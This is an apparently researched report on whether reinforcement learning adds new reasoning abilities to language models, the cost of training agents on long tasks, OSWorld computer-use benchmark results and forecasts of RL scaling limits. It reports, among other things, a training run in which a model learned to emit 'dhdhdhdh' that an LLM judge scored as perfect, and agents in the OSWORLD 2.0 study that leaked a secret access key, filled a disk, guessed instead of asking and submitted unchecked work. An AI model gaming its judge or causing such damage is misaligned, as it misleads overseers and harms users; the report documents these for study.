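In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using another language model to judge the reasoning. On this stricter count, the trained model stayed ahead all the way to 1,024 attempts. They argued that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, so rewarding right answers strengthens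 sound reasoning on average, even though the reward doesn't check the reasoning directly.

But guessing doesn't explain all of the original result. Yue and colleagues checked the base model's working by hand on the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The model had reached the right answer on 25 of these, and for 24 it had produced at least one valid solution. Their sample was small, but Wen and colleagues used a model as judge, which may have been stricter with a base model's less polished writing. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a program must pass a set of tests and a lucky guess is very unlikely.

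Saying that a base model "cannot solve" a problem has to mean that it does not solve it within a practical number of attempts, k. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero. With unlimited attempts, the base model would therefore solve everything, and no training could add to that.

A few hundred attempts may be practical for short problems, but on long tasks the chance of a lucky success shrinks with every step. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each of which must be right, and a base model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is 0.7%. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 99%, the model succeeds 37% of the time on a single attempt. By the logic of Yue and colleagues, it has learned nothing new, since the base model could already carry out every step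 and would eventually get all 100 right in one attempt. At 500 steps the base model would need about 10²³ attempts, so the difference between being more likely to succeed and being able to succeed no longer has practical meaning.

Agents can repair mistakes, so the actual numbers will be less extreme. But by this argument, a crossover seen on short mathematics problems may not appear on long tasks at any practical value of k.

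### Combining known skills

It is hard to tell from real benchmarks what a base model has already learned, so several groups built artificial tasks in which they controlled what the model knew. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of letters. To give an invented example, f might reverse a string and g might repeat its last letter. The model learned to predict the output of each function separately, but saw no combinations. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions then taught it to work out g(f(x)). This ability carried over to longer chains that the model had never practised, and to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

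Yuan and colleagues found that the model learned to combine functions only when the training problems required it. When they used reinforcement learning on single functions only, the model became very good at those but still could not combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same for mathematics. Models trained on separate skills often scored above 69% on each, but the gains seldom carried over to problems that needed both. On problems that required an unfamiliar strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

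Other experiments show that a model can know every sub-skill without learning to combine them through reinforcement learning alone. In *Select and Improve*, a 2026 study of chained algebra problems, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought no improvement, even though the model knew each part. Once the model had seen some worked examples with two parts, the same training extended its ability to the longer chains. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) measured the effect on chains of four string functions. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. After a supervised warm-up on combinations, accuracy was about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

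*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers the most convincing way to reconcile these results. It argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether the base model can carry out the separate steps and whether it ever produces a complete solution within the attempts that training allows. If the model does both, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, as Yue and colleagues found. If it can perform the steps but almost never produces a full solution, training can teach it to combine them, but only after a few attempts succeed and are rewarded. If it can't perform the steps, it needs other training first. In Qu's tests on three small models, some that could perform every step reliably still learned nothing, because they never produced a complete solution.

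*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that models failed to learn certain problems even though some of their attempts at them earned a reward.

Reinforcement learning can give a model a lead that lasts over many attempts if the model has already learned the individual skills a task requires. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model that had learned these skills before reinforcement learning was still well ahead of the model it started from at 512 attempts. When the skills had not been learned first, the starting model caught up by 32 attempts. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, presented in 2026, used an artificial language in which the researchers knew all the training data and could check every step. Rewarding only the final answer enabled the model to solve new problems that its base version rarely solved even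 with far more attempts.

Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on what "new" means. The models combined functions they had already seen, but most of what people call learning to solve harder problems also consists of combining known steps. Repairing a large program, for example, requires few operations that a base model couldn't perform separately.

### Tests on agents

Yue and colleagues suggested that tasks with many turns might break the pattern, and two studies from 2026 support them. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a small set of documents. Each model then had 64 attempts at each question, with up to five searches per attempt:

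| Type of problem (100 of each) | Solved before training | Solved after | Newly solved | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On questions where one search depended on another, the two models were almost level on a single attempt, and the trained model's lead grew with more attempts, the reverse of the crossover. Supervised training on the same 200 practice questions lowered the last row's total to 73, so the extra practice material cannot explain the gain. But the counts are small. If training had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still occur about 22% of the time. For the two search categories together, the split is ten to two, and one at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

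Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found the same pattern more broadly. Their trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew on four kinds of task: programming over several turns, calling software tools, querying databases and crossing a grid with holes in it.

To find out where the advantage came from, Zhu and colleagues then put a 4-billion-parameter model and its trained version in identical situations partway through a task and scored the next action of each. The trained version acted better in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the grid situations. After the team inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. From such a mistake, the trained agent completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, against 22.9% for the untrained one. Training had mainly improved recovery from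 errors, and the benefit depended on having time to recover. When the team allowed only a few turns, the trained agent's lead shrank, and on some tasks it fell behind.

The team also measured how likely each model was to produce the trained agent's successful runs on command-line tasks. The untrained model assigned single actions from these runs nearly as much probability as its own actions. Over a whole run, however, the trained agent was typically about e²²⁸, or 10⁹⁹, times more likely to produce that exact text. This exaggerates the difference in ability, because the untrained model could reach the same result in other words. But it illustrates how a model can assign a reasonable probability to every step and still almost never produce the whole sequence.

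### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Large commercial models have meanwhile solved previously unsolved problems. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

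Luck does not plausibly explain results like these, because one wrong step can ruin a long proof. Guessing can also fail when the answer is short. The AI model Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) describes the counterexample as very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

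These results are strong evidence against a low practical ceiling on models trained this way. If base models do set a limit, it is high enough for trained models to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Anyone would have inferred a far lower limit from a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on school competitions.

But these results don't show that reinforcement learning added the ability. Testing that would require giving the base versions of the same models the same problems, tools and number of attempts, which outsiders can't do because they have no access to those base models. The models of 2026 also had much stronger base models than the ones Yue and colleagues studied, so the ceiling may have risen. Their developers may also have used distillation or worked solutions by experts, which all sides agree can add abilities. And because Lean can reject faulty proofs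 automatically, a system can make a very large number of attempts and keep the one that works. This amounts to pass@k at a large k, where Yue and colleagues expected base models to do well.

### Verdict

The claim that reinforcement learning adds no new solutions did not hold as a general rule. In controlled experiments, models learned combinations that their earlier versions almost never produced. On agent tasks, the trained models kept or widened their lead when given more attempts, a possibility Yue and colleagues had allowed for.

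Their narrower finding holds for the models and methods they studied. On short problems with a single answer, reinforcement learning often makes a small model more reliable but leaves it unable to find some solutions it could find before. Wu and colleagues found the same after much longer training. Reinforcement learning also depends on the base model, because it has little to work with when the model lacks the necessary steps or never succeeds. No public test has measured how much it added to the models behind the 2026 proofs.

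## The cost of learning from long episodes

Reinforcement learning works only if some attempts succeed, and each attempt at a long task takes a lot of time and compute. A model learning to prepare tax returns might work for two hours, take several hundred actions and then receive only a 1 or a 0. A 0 doesn't show whether the model misread a receipt in the first minute or filled in the wrong box at the end. From 2020 onwards, several people argued that this would make agents slower and more expensive to train as their tasks got longer.

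### Cotra's effective horizon

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built this cost into a forecast of when AI might transform the economy. The forecast relied on what Cotra called the *effective horizon*, the amount of experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change has made a model better or worse. For predicting the next word, that is a moment's reading. For running a company, it could be years. Cotra's estimate of the training cost multiplied three numbers:

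training compute = compute per second of experience × effective horizon in seconds × number of samples

If a model needs a million samples, it needs about 12 days of experience with a horizon of one second and 114 years with a horizon of one hour. Many copies of the model can gather experience at the same time, which shortens the wait, but the longer horizon still requires 3,600 times as much compute.

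Cotra didn't know which horizon to use and considered values from one second to about 30 years. In 2022 Cotra gave more weight to the short ones. The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task, because a check halfway through shortens it, as does anything useful the model has already learned elsewhere. Much of the later disagreement is about how much shorter it is.

### Patel's bet against "Go do my taxes"

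In 2025 two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that they expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. These agents operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. In their example, a user says "Go do my taxes". The agent searches the user's email, Amazon orders and Slack messages, writes to people for missing invoices, and decides which purchases were business expenses. It asks the user about doubtful cases and submits Form 1040, the US individual tax return.

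Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, bet against this forecast for three reasons:

- Longer tasks need longer episodes. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can see whether it did the job right, and processing images of a screen takes more compute than processing text.
- Training data is scarce. The internet supplied vast amounts of text, but no comparable record of people using computers. Patel allowed that text might already teach a model a good deal about how interfaces work.
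- Simple ideas take a long time to get working. Two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, although training a model on checkable mathematics and programming problems sounds straightforward. Patel expected computer use to be much harder.

Only the first of these is an argument about long episodes. The others concern how quickly researchers could assemble data and fix problems.

Patel also gave even odds that by 2028 an agent would handle a small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including chasing people for invoices. He expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, but not agents that could carry out a project of that size from start to finish.

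### How much a final reward can teach

Toby Ord put numbers on the cost of long episodes in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The calculation uses bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

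I(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. The length of the episode doesn't appear in the formula, so a two-hour attempt can yield no more than a two-second one. The last column below shows how many tokens a model must write for each bit if an episode takes a million tokens.

| Success rate | Bits per episode | Tokens per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 million |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 million |
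| 1% | 0.08 | 12 million |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 million |
| 99% | 0.08 | 12 million |

At a 1% success rate, a success carries 6.6 bits of information because it is surprising, but it happens on average only once in a hundred attempts. Each failure carries about 0.014 bits because failure is expected.

Ord estimated that the reasoning problems used to train models like o1 took more than 10,000 tokens each. He guessed that tasks that take a person about an hour and a half would need a million. Learning to predict text offers up to 16 bits of information per token early in training and about 3 bits later. By these figures, a token of ordinary text offers at least 30,000 times as much information as a token of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and 3 million times as much as a token of reinforcement learning on the longer tasks.

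These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warned against reading too much into them. Because training on long tasks was plainly working, he did not conclude that it would fail. He guessed that reinforcement learning would produce deep skill in the areas developers chose to train and fewer unplanned improvements elsewhere.

### One reward spread over every action

A reward carries few bits, and training also applies it to good and bad steps alike. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained about this in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, calling it "sucking supervision through a straw". In his example, a model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns the model took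 before it found the solution.

Averaging over many attempts removes some of this noise. Suppose an agent attempts an expense claim 100 times. In half of the attempts, it checks the total before submitting, which raises its chance of success from 20% to 60%. In an independently chosen half, it opens the form from a menu instead of with a keyboard shortcut, which doesn't affect success. Typically, about 40 attempts will succeed, of which about 30 will include a check and about 20 will use the menu. Training reinforces checking because it is more common among successes than among all attempts, while the effects on the menu habit cancel out on average.

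But they cancel only on average, and a longer episode contains more irrelevant actions. In the simplest analysis, each action adds its own independent noise, so an episode with ten times as many actions requires about ten times as many attempts to identify the one that mattered. Each attempt also takes about ten times as much compute, so the total rises about a hundredfold. Karpathy's complaint therefore implies a steeper increase than Cotra's formula, in which compute grows in proportion to the horizon.

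The obvious remedy is to reward each step, which is called process supervision. Karpathy explained why this is hard to automate. A program can compare a final answer with the correct one, but judging a partial solution takes something like another language model, and a model trained against that judge will learn to produce wrong answers that the judge scores highly. He recalled one run in which the reward suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that was not in the judge's training data and that it scored as completely correct. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but the new judge will have other weaknesses. Karpathy thought such training might work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

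The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, agreed that fixing such examples one at a time would fail. He thought a better way of assigning credit was well within reach, but didn't propose one.

Karpathy's earlier work at OpenAI provides some evidence about why learning from long episodes is so inefficient. He worked on an agent that operated web pages with a mouse and keyboard, starting without a language model. It earned rewards too rarely to learn. Developers now train such agents on top of language models, which have already learned what a form or a login page is. If that knowledge raises the initial success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, an episode of the same length carries about 300 times as much information.

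### What the bit count leaves out

Ord noted that some bits of information are more valuable than others. Much of the information in ordinary text is about things like the exact wording of a hasty comment, whereas success or failure at a task is nearly always relevant to doing it. A model that can already check its work, but seldom does, may need only a little feedback to start checking every time. That would fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that training mainly improved agents' recovery from mistakes.

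Models can also learn some of what a long task requires from short ones, as Yuan and colleagues' model did with chains of functions. Short episodes can also take far fewer tokens to provide the same amount of information. A 1,000-token task with a 99% success rate yields one bit per 12,000 tokens, while a million-token task with a 1% success rate takes a thousand times as many tokens per bit. However, Ord pointed out that a reward provides little information when a model nearly always succeeds, so training for very high reliability is also inefficient. Some skills, such as noticing that an email has changed the job halfway through, may also rarely come up in short tasks.

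Intermediate checks add information, but less than they would if they were independent. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a test of long tasks on a computer, grades the final state of each task against an average of about 27 checkpoints. Used as a reward, 27 independent checkpoints could carry up to 27 bits. In the study's best result, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit and completed 20.6% of the tasks. If it had passed each checkpoint independently 54.8% of the time, it would have completed fewer than one task in ten million. Checkpoints therefore tend to pass or fail together, partly because some tasks are easier than others. Partial credit can also reward work that is of little use, such as a tax return that is 55% correct.

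Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a reply published alongside Patel's essay that AI would probably overcome inefficient learning through sheer quantity of training. Developers can build many practice tasks and spend heavily where feedback is scarce because every copy of the model benefits, whereas a person trained at great expense can fill only one job. Greenblatt thought that models still lagged behind people in judging their own results and in how much they learned from each experience, but that these were differences of degree and already shrinking.

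### Training on longer episodes

In experiments published in 2025, reinforcement learning worked on episodes of tens of steps. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model to repair real programs, with episodes of up to 131,000 tokens. The model scored 20% on SWE-bench Verified after supervised training on its own successful attempts, and 39% after reinforcement learning. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a similar gain for Kimi-Researcher, a web-search agent that averages 23 reasoning steps per task. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely through end-to-end reinforcement learning.

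Other researchers tried to find the action that mattered. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) used the fact that several attempts at the same task often pass through the same situation, such as the same web page. Their method compares the actions taken from that point in different attempts and credits each according to what followed. It needs neither a language model as judge nor extra attempts. On simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps, it scored more than 12 percentage points higher than DeepSeek's method of comparing whole attempts, and on a simulated shopping site more than 9 points higher. The method has less to compare when attempts share no situations, as happens when two agents write different programs.

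These episodes are still much shorter than real tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 made 318 tool calls per task on *OSWORLD 2.0*. The companies that train the strongest agents don't publish how long their training episodes are.

Developers have also worked on the shortage of practice material. In a December 2025 essay that Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described a supply chain of companies building practice environments for web browsers and Excel. He took this as a sign of weakness, because a person doesn't need to rehearse for every program. That is a fair point about how models learn, but the existence of these companies also means that money could buy much of the data he had said in June was missing. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* that it was turning real contract-handling workflows into training tasks,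 starting with those of one software firm.

Waiting for the result has been a smaller obstacle than Patel's two-hour figure suggested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that in simulated timings the model took roughly 40 minutes per task on a version of *OSWORLD 2.0*, whose tasks take people a median of 1.6 hours. At that speed, a thousand virtual computers would finish 36,000 episodes a day. Developers still have to pay for the compute, and the next section covers whether they can keep doing so.

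### The OSWorld record

The best-known test of how well AI agents use computers is OSWorld, which XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released in April 2024. The agent works on a real desktop and has to do things like edit a spreadsheet or change a setting. At launch the best model completed 12.2% of the tasks, while people completed 72.4%. In July 2025 the group fixed faulty tasks and published the new version, which it described in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025).

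| Date | System | Test | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model at launch | OSWorld | 12.2% |
| April 2024 | People | OSWorld | 72.4% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OSWorld-Verified | 75% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | OSWorld-Verified | 86.0% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% |
| Later in 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | OSWorld 2.0 | 44.3% |

According to Future Humanism (2026), GPT-5.4 was the first general-purpose model to pass the human score, nine months after Patel's essay. The human score comes from the original tasks, so the comparison with the corrected version is approximate, but later models are far enough ahead that this doesn't matter much.

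Training seems to account for most of the result. The August leaderboard reproduced in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 in a category for models that neither use a machine-readable description of the screen nor write code to control it. The best system of any kind scored 90.2%, only about four points more than Claude Fable 5.

However, a person needs about two minutes for the median task in the original OSWorld, so a high score shows little about learning from long episodes. *OSWORLD 2.0* has 108 tasks that are about 48 times as long. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark's main score counts a task as complete only if every checkpoint passes. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, according to a table compiled by R&D World (2026), and 13.0% on OSWorld 2.0.

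Within the new test, success also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models in that comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes, so a pass-or-fail reward on those tasks would have given them nothing to learn from. Even on the full set, one attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 at list prices, and at its success rate the result carried 0.73 bits of information, or about $99 per bit. Developers pay less than list price to run their own models.

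Claude Opus 5 has since completed 44.3% of tasks on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, more than twice the June record, with a partial score of 77.7%. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but only on the tasks that work without an internet connection, so it can't be compared with the 44.3%. Claude Opus 5's partial score on the same subset was 70.2%. Since the two scores are so close, Astra probably also leaves many of these tasks unfinished.

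### Can an agent do someone's taxes?

One *OSWORLD 2.0* task resembles the errand that Douglas and Bricken described. The agent must file an expense claim by following a PDF guide, finding the employee's details in an old report, finding the right amounts in messy receipts, and matching them to email and bank records. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

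Across the whole test, XLANG Lab found that agents handled single actions well but forgot stated constraints, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted without checking. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. Newer models have improved since these observations were made in June, but any one of these failures could spoil a tax return.

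Evidence about actual taxes covers only parts of the errand Douglas and Bricken described. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra includes a demonstration titled "Filling in a Form 1040", which is the errand's last stage. OpenAI's *Basis completes a tax workbook 2x faster with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test by an accounting-software firm in which the model completed a 50-tab workbook in half the time its predecessor took. This is substantial professional work, but the headline result is about speed, and it comes from a customer story on OpenAI's own website. Neither example shows an agent collecting the records, pursuing missing invoices and filing a correct return by itself.

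More general office tests also show a gap. GPT-6 Astra completed 41.4% of AutomationBench, while GPT-5.6 Sol had completed 18.1%. fame systems' *IT Trends & Tips for Users* describes the benchmark as a simulation of multi-step office tasks across several applications.

Even a high completion rate wouldn't make an agent dependable, because some failures do damage. One agent in the *OSWORLD 2.0* study uploaded a project to a code-sharing site together with a secret access key. Another detected 398 MB of free space on a computer and still downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk. On an OpenAI safety test made of computer tasks chosen to provoke such behavior, the rate of bad outcomes fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. The tasks are deliberately difficult, so neither figure estimates the rate in ordinary use.

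Opinions of the product differ in the same way. *GPT-6 Astra and the Fourth Exponential* (Kim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling computer use "very accurate, efficient, and reliable" now. Kim had found computer use slow and clumsy a year earlier, but reported that Astra handled basic spreadsheet tasks with ease. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) observed in September that letting an AI operate the computer was still not mainstream. Few users have therefore tested Brockman's description, though low use doesn't prove that the agents are unreliable, since people adopt new tools slowly.

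### Verdict

Patel's forecast stands with less than four weeks of 2026 left. The public evidence doesn't show an agent that someone could trust to do their taxes, from scattered records to a filed return. His date of 2028 for a small business remains untested, though the past year's progress makes it look cautious.

His reasons held up less well than his forecast. Agents passed the human score on short computer-use tasks within nine months, and their completion of tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours more than doubled in the second half of 2026. If long episodes and scarce data limit this kind of training, the limit has moved well beyond where it seemed to be in June 2025.

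Ord's claim also *stands* as a matter of arithmetic, because a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, however long the episode. But progress was fast despite the low rate of information per token, since models start with so much knowledge and developers can supply checks, shorter practice tasks and many attempts. Ord's guess that skills would become narrower is *untested*, because outsiders don't know which tasks the companies trained on.

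Karpathy accurately described how training spreads a single reward over every action, and that method still has the weakness he identified. Feng and colleagues have shown one way to avoid it for tasks of up to 50 steps. No one has publicly tested whether a language model can judge the steps of a much longer task without the trained model learning to fool it.

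## Forecasts that reinforcement learning would run out of room

Even if agents can learn from long episodes, developers have to pay for more episodes each year. In 2025 and early 2026, several forecasters argued that gains from reinforcement learning had come quickly because developers started with so little of it, and that the gains would slow once it took up a large share of all training compute. Two research teams also fitted curves to training runs and found that scores levelled off at a value they could predict. Most of these predictions included a date or a number.

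### Tenfold growth every few months

Josh You argued in *How far can reasoning models scale?*, a May 2025 essay for Epoch AI, that the rapid growth in compute for reinforcement learning could not last. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1 and said that it took ten times as much training compute, which Josh You interpreted as compute for reinforcement learning. At that pace, it would grow a thousandfold in a year. The compute for a whole training run, including the stage in which the model learns to predict text, was growing about fourfold a year. Because reinforcement learning is part of that total, its compute can't grow faster than the total for long.

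At those rates, the compute used for reinforcement learning would grow tenfold relative to total compute about every five months. It would catch up in 10 months if it started 100 times smaller, and in 15 months if it started 1,000 times smaller.

Josh You had little information about how far reinforcement learning lagged behind the largest training runs in compute. Those runs used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A colleague had estimated that the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1 used about 6 × 10²³ and cost around $1 million. A gap of that size, roughly 170-fold, would close in 11 months. NVIDIA and Microsoft had trained reasoning models with less, but those models had first learned from the written reasoning of stronger ones, so their compute was a poor guide to what a leading model needs. He concluded that reinforcement learning might catch up "perhaps within a year", after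 which its compute could grow only about fourfold a year.

Josh You was more cautious about what this meant for progress, writing only that it "may slow down", and he thought it very likely that o3 was not at the ceiling. Progress could continue at the same speed if better data and algorithms had produced most of the gains, or stall earlier if developers ran out of suitable problems.

### What OpenAI's charts imply

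Five months later, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimated how much each increase in compute improved performance. When OpenAI launched o1, it had published two charts of the model's scores on the AIME mathematics competition. When the model used 100 times as much compute to answer, its score rose from roughly 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose from about 33% to 66%. The slope for training is half as steep, so getting from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

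Ord then compared this with the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times as much compute for pre-training on text. Earlier estimates suggested that a similar improvement from letting a model use more compute to answer would take about 1,000 times as much. The AIME charts imply that the increase for reinforcement learning has twice as many zeros, which makes it a million-fold.

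Developers could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the bill. The table applies Ord's reasoning to a tenfold increase from different starting points, with the cost of learning from text set at 1:

| Cost of RL before | Total before | Total after a tenfold increase in RL | Total cost multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 |
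| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached the third row by July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. One more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning, but Ord expected that to be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Further gains would then depend mostly on letting models think for longer, which adds to the cost of each use.

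The arithmetic in the table is correct, but the slopes are less certain. Ord read them from charts of one company's results on one mathematics competition, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts. The million-fold figure is also the product of several rough estimates. More importantly, the calculation assumes that developers keep using compute about as efficiently as OpenAI did then. A better training method could produce the same gain with far less compute.

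### A slowdown in 2026 or 2027

In early 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *METR Time Horizons*, turned these arguments into a forecast about a measured quantity. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, had originally doubled every seven months. Among models released in 2024 and 2025, it was doubling about every three and a half. For a doubling time of d months,

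growth per year = 2^(12/d)

so the horizon had gone from growing about 3.3-fold a year to growing about tenfold. The author's best guess was that growth would begin to slow in 2026 and return to the seven-month pace in 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending.

After such a slowdown, models would have improved at the old pace but stayed about two years ahead of the old trend. Two years of doubling every three and a half months lengthen the horizon about 116-fold, compared with 11-fold at the old pace. The post also allowed for the opposite outcome, in which AI speeds up its own development and growth accelerates.

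A commenter thought the slowdown had already begun. Time horizons at an 80% success rate had improved quickly until o3, then seemed to return to their earlier slope. Claude Opus 4.6 had a very long 50% horizon in February 2026, but its 80% horizon was still close to the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. Another commenter took this mismatch as a sign that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures, and pointed out that some METR staff thought so too.

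### Ceilings fitted to training runs

These forecasts concern limits on money and chips. Other researchers looked for limits in the learning process that might stop a model from improving no matter how much compute its developer could buy.

One possible limit comes from the loss of variety in a model's attempts. A model assigns a probability p to each possible next token, and the *entropy* H measures how spread out those probabilities are:

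H = −Σ p ln p

If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy H is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, H is about 0.06, and if the model is certain, H is zero. Reinforcement learning usually lowers entropy because it makes rewarded choices more likely. Eventually the model's attempts become so similar that training has almost nothing new to reward.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that performance rose along a simple curve as entropy fell:

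R = −a · exp(H) + b

R is the reward, in practice the share of test problems solved, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. H can't fall below zero, and exp(0) is 1, so R can't exceed b − a. With invented values of 0.2 for a and 0.8 for b, the model solves 40% of problems at an entropy of 0.69, 58% at 0.1, and 60% at zero. It therefore makes almost all of its possible gain before the entropy runs out.

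Cui and colleagues fitted the curve using 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and programming problems without any measures to preserve entropy. When the team limited updates on the small share of tokens that caused most of the fall in entropy, entropy stayed higher and the models scored better. The ceiling of b − a therefore applied to training that let entropy collapse.

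Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted performance directly to compute, using an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 1,000 hours on one graphics chip. It scores 40% after 1,000 hours, 56% after 10,000 and just under 60% after 100,000, so the first tenfold increase in compute adds 16 points and the second adds 3. The middle of this curve looks like a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and Ord assumed that OpenAI's charts showed that part.

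The experiments took more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model, and measured success on mathematics problems kept out of training. A curve fitted to the early part of one run predicted its later results well, up to 100,000 chip-hours. Developers can therefore use the method to help decide whether to continue a run.

In the same experiments, many changes to the training recipe only made the model reach about the same ceiling sooner, but some raised the ceiling. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. A curve fitted before that change would have put the limit at 52%, even though raising it did not require a new kind of training.

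A fitted ceiling applies to one combination of base model, training problems, algorithm and test. Liu and colleagues' model, for example, had levelled off but began to improve again when they gave it more attempts at each problem. A fitted curve cannot establish a ceiling for reinforcement learning as a whole, because that ceiling would have to hold for every such change, including untried ones. The curves do show that adding compute without changing the rest of the setup eventually gains very little.

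### From one hour to 27

The best available record for checking the slowdown forecasts is METR's series of time horizons. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR (2026) revised its task set in January and recalculated many of the results. The table uses the revised figures for the first four models, and a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6:

| First reported | Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
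|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
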